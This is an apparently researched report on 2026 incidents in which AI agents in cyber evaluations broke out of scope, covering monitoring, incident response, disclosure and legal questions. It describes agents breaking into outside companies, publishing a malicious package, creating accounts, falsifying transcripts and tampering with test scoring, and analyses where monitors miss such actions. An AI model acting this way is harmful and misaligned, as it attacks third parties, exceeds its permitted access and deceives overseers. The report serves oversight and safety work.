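| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | Up to 3 months |
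| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 incident | January | August | 7 months |

AISI was the quickest. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change the agent had proposed on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

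But AISI had not built this monitoring to watch the evaluation, and it might not have raised an alert if the agent had kept to ordinary connections, which the test allowed. According to the timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, an outsider also publicly challenged the agent's malicious change while the agent was still running.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the test. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan for open ports inside the research environment. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to stop, and it continued for another week, until the agents' activity brought Artifactory down.

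Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the July intrusion, because the agents later used different flaws in a rebuilt version of the service. But it would have given OpenAI two more weeks to investigate before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitoring tool had worked and the responders had understood much of what it found, but the decision about whether to stop the test had failed.

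Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

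Nobody raised the alarm during Anthropic's incidents. When Anthropic published its disclosure in July, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic began looking on 23 July because OpenAI had made its own disclosure two days earlier. That same day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified the three incidents the next day, though the earliest had gone unnoticed since April.

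Anthropic's previous practice helps to explain this. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If six runs in a large collection are bad, a random 10 per cent sample has a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁶).

### Two searches of old transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six bad runs, which made up the three incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly and had many transcripts to review. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have had internet access.

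Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in it. A search limited to runs with suspected internet access will miss any run that the evaluator wrongly believes was offline. Anthropic had already made that mistake when it told its models they had no internet access.

The second search was much broader, covering about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 per cent, for further review. Claude then reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person more than 17 years of nonstop work at a minute per transcript.

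The first stage of a search like this can produce many false alarms, because the second stage will remove them, but it should miss few real cases, because no later stage checks what it discards. Searching for web addresses suits this purpose because it doesn't require judging whether an attack was authorised.

The second search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also knew about the four before the search began, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

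The result also provides little evidence about less serious behaviour, such as the actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed a month later. To find such cases, evaluators have to search for more than signs of a cyberattack.

Transcripts may not be reliable either. METR found falsified passages in some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Evaluators can rely less on transcripts by also keeping network logs on a system the agent can't reach.

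### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Six bad runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for its search, but suppose for illustration that a detector catches all six and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless runs. It would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only one flag in 236 would point to a bad run. At 15 minutes per flag, a person would need about 350 hours to check them all.

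The same detector would be much more useful on AISI's test, where 10 of the 122 runs were bad, because it would raise about one false alarm for every ten real ones. A monitor that performs well on a collection of known incidents can therefore be almost unusable in routine testing, where a far smaller share of runs are bad.

Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic encountered a version of this when it used automated monitors to look for flawed training environments. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

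A blocking monitor needs a lower error rate because it has to judge every action in a run. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the run that led to the malicious package. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 85 per cent of runs of that length (1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰⁰). To limit that to 1 per cent of runs, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 190,000.

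The damage a false alarm does depends on how the monitor responds. Blocking one action and letting the agent continue may barely affect the test, although the agent's score could drop if that action was essential to the exercise. A monitor that ends the whole task, as Anthropic's new classifier does, could waste more than a day's work. Ending a run is therefore easier to justify over a specific sign, such as unexpected internet access, than over a general impression that the agent's behaviour looks dangerous.

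Monitoring can also affect training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to behave well. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid creating this incentive. Most of its training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

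### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's incidents

For its September assessment, Anthropic ran several existing monitors on transcripts of its three main incidents. None had been running during the incidents themselves. The cyber classifiers ship with released models such as Claude Fable 5. The auto-mode classifier is part of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, where it checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. The offline monitor checks transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage.

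| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have refused 66% of actions | Would have refused 7% of actions | Would have refused 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Would probably have missed the incident | Would have flagged the incident | Would have flagged the incident |

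The cyber classifiers did best, but their result is the least useful to an evaluator. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because these described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a harmless run of the same exercise just as quickly. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. These results show that the safeguards on released models would have prevented the attacks, as Anthropic had said in July, but not that they can distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

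Anthropic judged that the auto-mode classifier would have prevented harm in two of the three incidents. In a limited number of re-runs, the company also let models continue after the classifier blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried something similar to the blocked action, and the classifier blocked that too. The internal research model rarely continued an attack after being blocked, but the classifier would have let through 93 per cent of its actions.

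Together, the auto-mode classifier and the offline monitor would have caught all three incidents, although each would have missed one. This supports using several monitors that work in different ways. However, only the offline monitor would have caught the research model, and its warning would have come after the break-in. Anthropic is working to make its offline monitoring more robust and has added another classifier that looks for incidents like these.

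Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it gives no rates of misses or false alarms. OpenAI says the monitors it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In a preliminary test, a second OpenAI system, which reviews risky actions before they execute, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

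Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood. A fairer test would use behaviour the monitor's designers had not seen and include thousands of ordinary hacking runs to measure false alarms. An evaluator could also hide a few simulated out-of-scope actions among ordinary runs and count how many the monitor and its human reviewers find.

### When to stop a run

An alert protects outsiders only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

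Under this rule, responders must justify continuing a run. On 27 June, they had confirmed that agents were misusing Artifactory, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false, and the rule would have required them to pause. An unnecessary pause delays a test, but this is usually less harmful than stopping too late, which gives the agent more time to act on outsiders.

But notification and assessment could together take an hour, which is fast enough only for some incidents. OpenAI's agents needed almost 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters, so responders would have had time to intervene. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems in less than an hour, before PyPI's automated security removed it. When an action takes effect at once, such as publishing a package or sending an email, the evaluator needs to block it first and have a person review it afterwards.

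OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. Another tool will let responders stop every run of a given test or every run that uses a given type of agent. They needed such a tool in July. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still in use and shut it down.

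Stopping a single run may not end the problem if agents share accounts, as they did in AISI's test. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* traces the sharing to an access token that one agent left in public view and GPT-5.6 Sol later recovered in another run. AISI was right to stop all the agents, because if it had ended only the run that set off the alert, agents in other runs could have continued with the same account.

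Responders also have to remove what the agents leave behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and shut down six groups of containers they had started. Any of the accounts could have let a later agent back in, as leftover key material had on 19 July.

In a test run by an outside company or institute, the developer may not see the alert. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July, and from AISI on 3 August, that its models had taken actions affecting third parties. It is now reviewing how it expects outside testers to monitor runs and when it expects them to stop one. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. If the tester and developer agree in advance on when to stop a run, the tester can do so immediately, without asking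 the developer whether the behaviour is serious enough.

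## After a test reaches outsiders: notice, investigation and law

Stopping a run does not undo what the agent has already done to other people. They may still be using passwords it stole or files it altered, and they may not know that anything happened. The evaluator therefore has to keep the evidence, tell the people affected and the authorities, and publish an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all took most of these steps in the summer of 2026.

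| Evaluator | Stopped the runs | Told those affected | Told the authorities | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face intrusion) | From 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, then the owners of other services | Named none in its first notice | 21 July |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | 23 July | 27 July, except one organisation it had not yet reached | Named none in its first account | 30 July |
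| AISI | 28 July | GitHub and others by 4 August | Briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on 28 July | 4 August |

Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July and told OpenAI about a similar case two days later. Irregular published its own account on 14 August and promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

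### Keeping the evidence

Preserved files helped OpenAI connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had stored files on another company's service, and responders copied them before removing them from public view. Hugging Face recognised the credentials in the files and reported that its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. If responders had deleted the files to limit the damage, without copying them first, the two companies might have taken longer to realise they were investigating the same attack.

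Containment can also hinder an investigation, as it did when OpenAI deactivated its research model. Deactivation was a sensible precaution because the model had just broken into another company. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so investigators could still run it later under tighter controls.

METR received transcripts with approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within its limits on time and computing. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. If evaluators log the time of every action on a separate system, investigators can match an agent's commands to a victim's records much more easily.

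Agents may also have altered the evidence before anyone collected it. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after other agents had regained administrator access to the service that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out.

### Telling the people affected

The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected the intrusions. Without its notice, they might never have replaced stolen credentials or fixed the weaknesses that Claude had used. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday. The earliest intrusion was about three months old by then, so waiting over the weekend probably added little risk. But an evaluator can't be sure of that without checking whether anyone else has used the same weakness.

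Hugging Face, by contrast, had already detected the attack and closed the entry point, but it did not know who the attacker was. A useful notice therefore includes technical details that the recipient can search for in its own logs, such as addresses, account names and times. Anthropic gave such details to the team that runs PyPI, where Claude had published its malicious package.

A notice can also start a legal deadline. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation must generally tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An organisation that first hears of a breach from an evaluator may have to work out within those 72 hours whose data the agent took, so it needs the relevant parts of the transcript immediately.

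Some of those affected are hard to identify, but a platform can often reach people whom the evaluator knows only by an account name. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with. Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the organisations in its July disclosure, but by 9 September it had notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

Developers that share an evaluator also need prompt notice. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which was quick. AISI took longer. OpenAI learned on 3 August that one of its models was involved, six days after AISI stopped the runs and one day before AISI published. A developer that hears earlier can check whether the same model is doing similar things in its other tests. Contracts could require an evaluator that suspects a fault in an environment to immediately warn every customer that uses it.

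### Telling the authorities and the public

AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI is part of the government, so it could presumably work out whom to call more easily than a private company with victims in several countries could.

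Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder) before anyone knew that it came from a test. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. An evaluator that identifies itself quickly can at least keep the police from investigating the intrusion as the work of a criminal gang.

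Publishing quickly can make a notice less accurate. OpenAI published its first notice a day after linking its agents to the attack. A week later, it clarified that the "pre-release model" in that notice was a research prototype it had never meant to release. METR later found that the notice's account of the agents' motives was incomplete. Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents, and in September it withdrew its confident statements about what the models had believed. It said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

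AISI published a week after its alert and was more cautious on this point, writing that it could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Outsiders soon need to know which systems an agent reached, what it took and who should check their records. An early notice can state these facts and leave the explanation of why the agent did it for later.

Researchers may want more than a summary. Delangue asked OpenAI to release its agents' traces, detailed records of their actions, so that the whole research community could study them, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Anthropic has published the transcript of the run that produced the malicious PyPI package, but it initially held back the others to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR's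 report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Protecting victims is a good reason to redact names and weaknesses, but it would not justify withholding an agent's reasoning about its own task.

### Two agreements with METR

An organisation that investigates its own incident decides what to look for and what to publish. METR has proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

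METR has since agreed terms with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two agreements differ considerably.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | METR spoke with nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
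| Models | METR could not run the main model involved | The two discussed access to the relevant models in July |
| METR's findings | Published on 26 August | Apparently unpublished as of early December |

The investigators first went to OpenAI for two days at the end of July. On their first two visits, they saw about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could leave out agents that had used the message board without joining the attack. After METR noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

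The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The benchmark contained impossible tasks, so the question was worth asking, but a developer might welcome it because a faulty benchmark takes some of the blame off its model.

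METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the agreement. METR states at the top of its report that, apart from marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

An investigator that refuses payment can still have an incentive to go easy on a company. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The same incentive exists in Anthropic's review and would exist in any investigation that a company can decline to host.

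Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report posted on the online forum LessWrong, thought the terms were too restrictive. One commenter objected that METR had analysed the transcripts with a model that took part in the attack, calling this "laughably unacceptable" if models really were scheming together. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

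METR acknowledges this weakness. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided that by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did to analyse the attack.

The limits on METR's review matter more to anyone who wants to know why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or plans to fix the problems. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking that report's claims was also out of scope. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of the 27 June alert, after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

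OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. But OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist its lawyers, and US courts sometimes let companies keep such work confidential.

Even under these terms, METR showed that OpenAI's first explanation of the attack was incomplete, which is good evidence that the investigation was worthwhile. If METR's eight-week review of Anthropic began on 9 September, when the company announced the agreement, it ended in early November.

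AISI said in August that it was still settling the scope of a similar review by METR. The findings of that review do not appear to be public either.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a test

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. By October 2026, it had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the incidents were under investigation. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

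Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests on 9 October without naming the companies. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether they run the models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place before the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions."

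Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the exclusion broadly. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". On this view, an agent that escapes from a test has not been put into service, because nobody supplied it to anyone for use. Scannell also said the law's drafters had never envisaged such escapes.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a narrower reading, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The requests included a question about whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, and the answer would matter a great deal to this argument.

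Commission insiders have also suggested a different basis for a case, which is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Article 55 of the Act offers some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. A developer could reply that Article 2(8) excludes development work from the Act, so this duty does not apply.

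The wording of the exclusion seems to support Scannell where a company never released the model, as with OpenAI's research prototype. The exclusion fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU when the test began, the test did not take place before the model reached the market. But Sol played only a small part in the attack, so a case based on Sol alone would leave out most of the attack.

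The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's browsing test on live websites comes closer to that definition than OpenAI's hacking test, which was supposed to stay in a sandbox. So the exception could apply more readily to a company that deliberately connects an agent to the internet than to one whose agent breaks out of its sandbox.

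The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents all happened before the later date, so the companies may dispute whether the AI Office can penalise them for that conduct.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

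These duties fall on the company that provides the model. If an outside evaluator leaves a network open, as in Irregular's environments, the Commission would still expect the developer to meet them, so developers have a strong reason to check their evaluators' work.

### When nobody intended the break-in

Legislators wrote computer-misuse laws with human intruders in mind. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular or AISI intended to attack an outsider.

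An agent can't be charged with a crime because the law does not treat it as a person. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to attribute the agent's conduct to the company that ran it. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that its instructions did not authorise it to attack Hugging Face. If an employee had written that before breaking in, it would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. But it is unclear whether a court would accept an agent's reasoning as proof of what a company knew or intended.

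The legal position would change if staff saw an agent attacking an outsider and let it continue, because they could no longer call the access an accident. OpenAI's decision on 27 June was not such a case. Its staff knew that agents were misusing the company's own systems, but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun.

A California lawsuit may test some of these questions. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly. It lets owners and lessees of the affected computers or data sue if they suffered damage or loss, so the nonprofit's connection to Hugging Face could matter as much as whether OpenAI acted knowingly.

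Hugging Face has the more obvious claim to compensation. Instead of suing, Delangue publicly asked OpenAI in July to commit $100 million. Hugging Face could also sue for negligence by showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, without having to prove that anyone intended the attack. Its best evidence might be that OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over its package service. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the known flaw and that the agents then exploited flaws nobody had known about.

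Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October, the commission reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Consumer protection law may avoid the problem of intent, because a regulator can examine whether a company's public statements about safety were accurate.

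### Reporting duties in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

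The definition is narrow. Most of it concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and none of the known incidents caused any. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That part excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception.

OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their transcripts and with the scoring of their test. ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception might not apply. But METR found only small-scale falsification and little sign of intent to deceive people. That makes it harder to argue that the behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe. If the duty applied and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report.

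Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well because, although its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic says they never tried to conceal it. A developer could therefore discover that its model had broken into several companies during a test and have no duty under this law to report it. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a company can comply without the public learning what happened.

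## Deciding when access exceeds what is safe

Reporting duties and lawsuits come after an agent has reached outsiders. The rules that could stop a risky test beforehand come mostly from developers and evaluators, who began publishing them in August 2026, and from voluntary government guidance.

### The published rules

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents. It resumed them with the practices it published on 31 August. Anthropic asks every organisation testing those models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt these practices. By default, the agent has no internet access, and the sandbox may connect only to the model's API. If a test needs more, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model acts outside its declared scope. The default is strict enough that even a package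 service like the one OpenAI's agents escaped through would need an exception.

In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its own evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its network controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

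AISI's rule concerns whether a test needs internet access, while Anthropic's also concerns whether anyone could stop an agent that misused it. In the July test, the agents needed internet access for tools, but there was no monitor built to watch them. AISI has since added such monitoring, but in August it described this as a separate change, not a condition for granting access.

OpenAI and Irregular had decided less by August. OpenAI had listed questions for its review of third-party testing but had not answered them. It also planned to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. Irregular had promised a white paper that would discuss standards for internet access, but it does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026.

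| Rules | Default | What the evaluator must show first | Who decides | What ends a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No internet, only the model's API | The test needs access, and out-of-scope runs can be reliably detected and halted | Anthropic, working with the evaluator | Any breach of the declared scope |
| Anthropic, for its own tests since October | No live internet | Monitoring reliably catches unintended actions | Anthropic | An escape attempt or unexpected internet access |
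| AISI | Internet access is no longer standard | A justification for access | AISI | Monitoring can flag or block an out-of-scope action, but AISI's August report has no rule for ending the run |
| OpenAI, for outside tests | None announced in August | A question for the review | OpenAI assesses requests | A question for the review |
| Irregular | Controlled access where realism requires it | A recorded set-up agreed with the customer | Irregular and its customer | No rule in its August account |

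In autumn 2026, the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident. This matters because agents can escape again, as OpenAI's did within a day of being restarted on 7 July.

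Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of cyber capability. It covers higher-risk tests, in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI came close to doing that in July, when it assumed that safety-trained models did not need to be told to leave real people alone.

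### What evaluators may see and what a model may touch

Two other proposals from 2026 also set out levels of "access", but they mean an evaluator's access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- At AL1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its outputs, with minimal information about how the developer built it.
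- At AL2, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about it.
- At AL3, they have full access to its internals and comprehensive information.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same levels in a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. In the matrix, prompting a model carries a medium risk of theft, because someone could use many of its answers to train a copy. Reading its internals carries a high risk, because someone could steal the weights directly.

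These ratings mainly help a developer protect its model from people, whereas limits on an agent's network access protect other people from the model. Hurel and colleagues list model misbehaviour as a separate kind of risk and focus on deliberate attacks and accidents by humans. One of their access types does cover the model's surroundings, including code execution and network connections. But the risks they link to it are stolen credentials, access that continues after it should have ended, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, none of which includes an agent attacking a stranger.

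We can infer little about what an agent can do from what its evaluators can see. One evaluator could study a model's weights while the model runs on an isolated machine. Another could have no access to the internals but connect the model to a browser and an email account.

Evaluators may need more access to a model as it becomes more capable. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for step changes. But a more capable model is also more dangerous on the open internet, so evaluators may need to give it less access to other systems.

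The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025. Hurel and colleagues cite it to explain the purposes of these assessments, such as confirming that a developer's own tests are sound. They do not cite it on what an agent is allowed to access.

### Anthropic's test for exceptions

The most specific published test for granting internet access is Anthropic's, which requires that evaluators can "reliably detect and halt" out-of-scope runs. But Anthropic does not define "reliably" or say what evidence it would accept.

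One kind of evidence would be a trial that plants out-of-scope actions among ordinary runs. If the monitor catches all of 300 varied examples, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of such actions, because a monitor that missed 1 per cent would catch all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The examples would need to include some in the late stages of long runs, where Irregular's incidents usually occurred, and some that don't look like hacking, such as sending a false statement through a web form.

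The evaluator would also have to show that it can stop a run in time. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. However, revoking a credential does not close an account that the agent opened for itself on someone else's website.

An evaluator could meet this standard and still allow harm. Under the practices for partners, a monitor should end a run that violates the scope, but it doesn't have to block the action before it happens, as Anthropic's own classifier does. An evaluator could therefore satisfy the wording of the exception with a monitor that stops each run only after its first harmful action.

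The declared scope may also be incomplete. In AISI's July test, the prompt named the practice networks as targets and listed several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify how agents could use the internet. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside network services and exposed a server on its test machine to the public internet. The server held attack code meant for the practice network. AISI considered these actions unsanctioned because they involved outside services and weren't needed for the task. A monitor that checked only which system the agent meant to attack would have found an authorised target and might have let the run continue.

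The false murder tip exposed a similar gap in Anthropic's list of forbidden actions, which did not rule out submitting forms. NIST, NSA and CISA define an incident more broadly, to include significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits set by the operator. This definition is useful for deciding afterwards whether something went wrong, but it is harder to build into a monitor, which has to infer limits that nobody wrote down.

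A monitor that is itself a language model may also adopt the agent's point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack. If an agent wrongly concludes that a real company is part of the exercise, a monitor that reads its reasoning might conclude the same.

How good a monitor needs to be depends on how often the model goes out of scope. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of the runs in which this happens. At Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test (about 21 per cent), it would miss about two bad runs for every 1,000 runs. At Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, it would miss no more than about one for every million runs. The evaluator would need to know the model's rate roughly to decide whether the monitor is good enough, but that is hard to know before testing the model.

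### Judging risk before measuring ability

The same circularity affects any rule that ties access to risk. How much access is safe depends on the model's capabilities and tendencies, which evaluators are running the test to measure. Developers and evaluators have dealt with this in several ways.

AISI kept internet access open for too long because it relied on experience with earlier models. Past results are useful when a new model differs only slightly from the last one, but least useful after a large jump in ability, when the evaluator most needs a good estimate. The levels Charnock and colleagues propose have the same weakness, because somebody has to decide whether a new model is a minor update or a step change before outside evaluators have tested it.

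Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators more information about the model, such as the results of internal tests. If those results show that the model often tries to get around restrictions, the evaluator has a good reason to keep it offline. However, the developer may have missed the behaviour too. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

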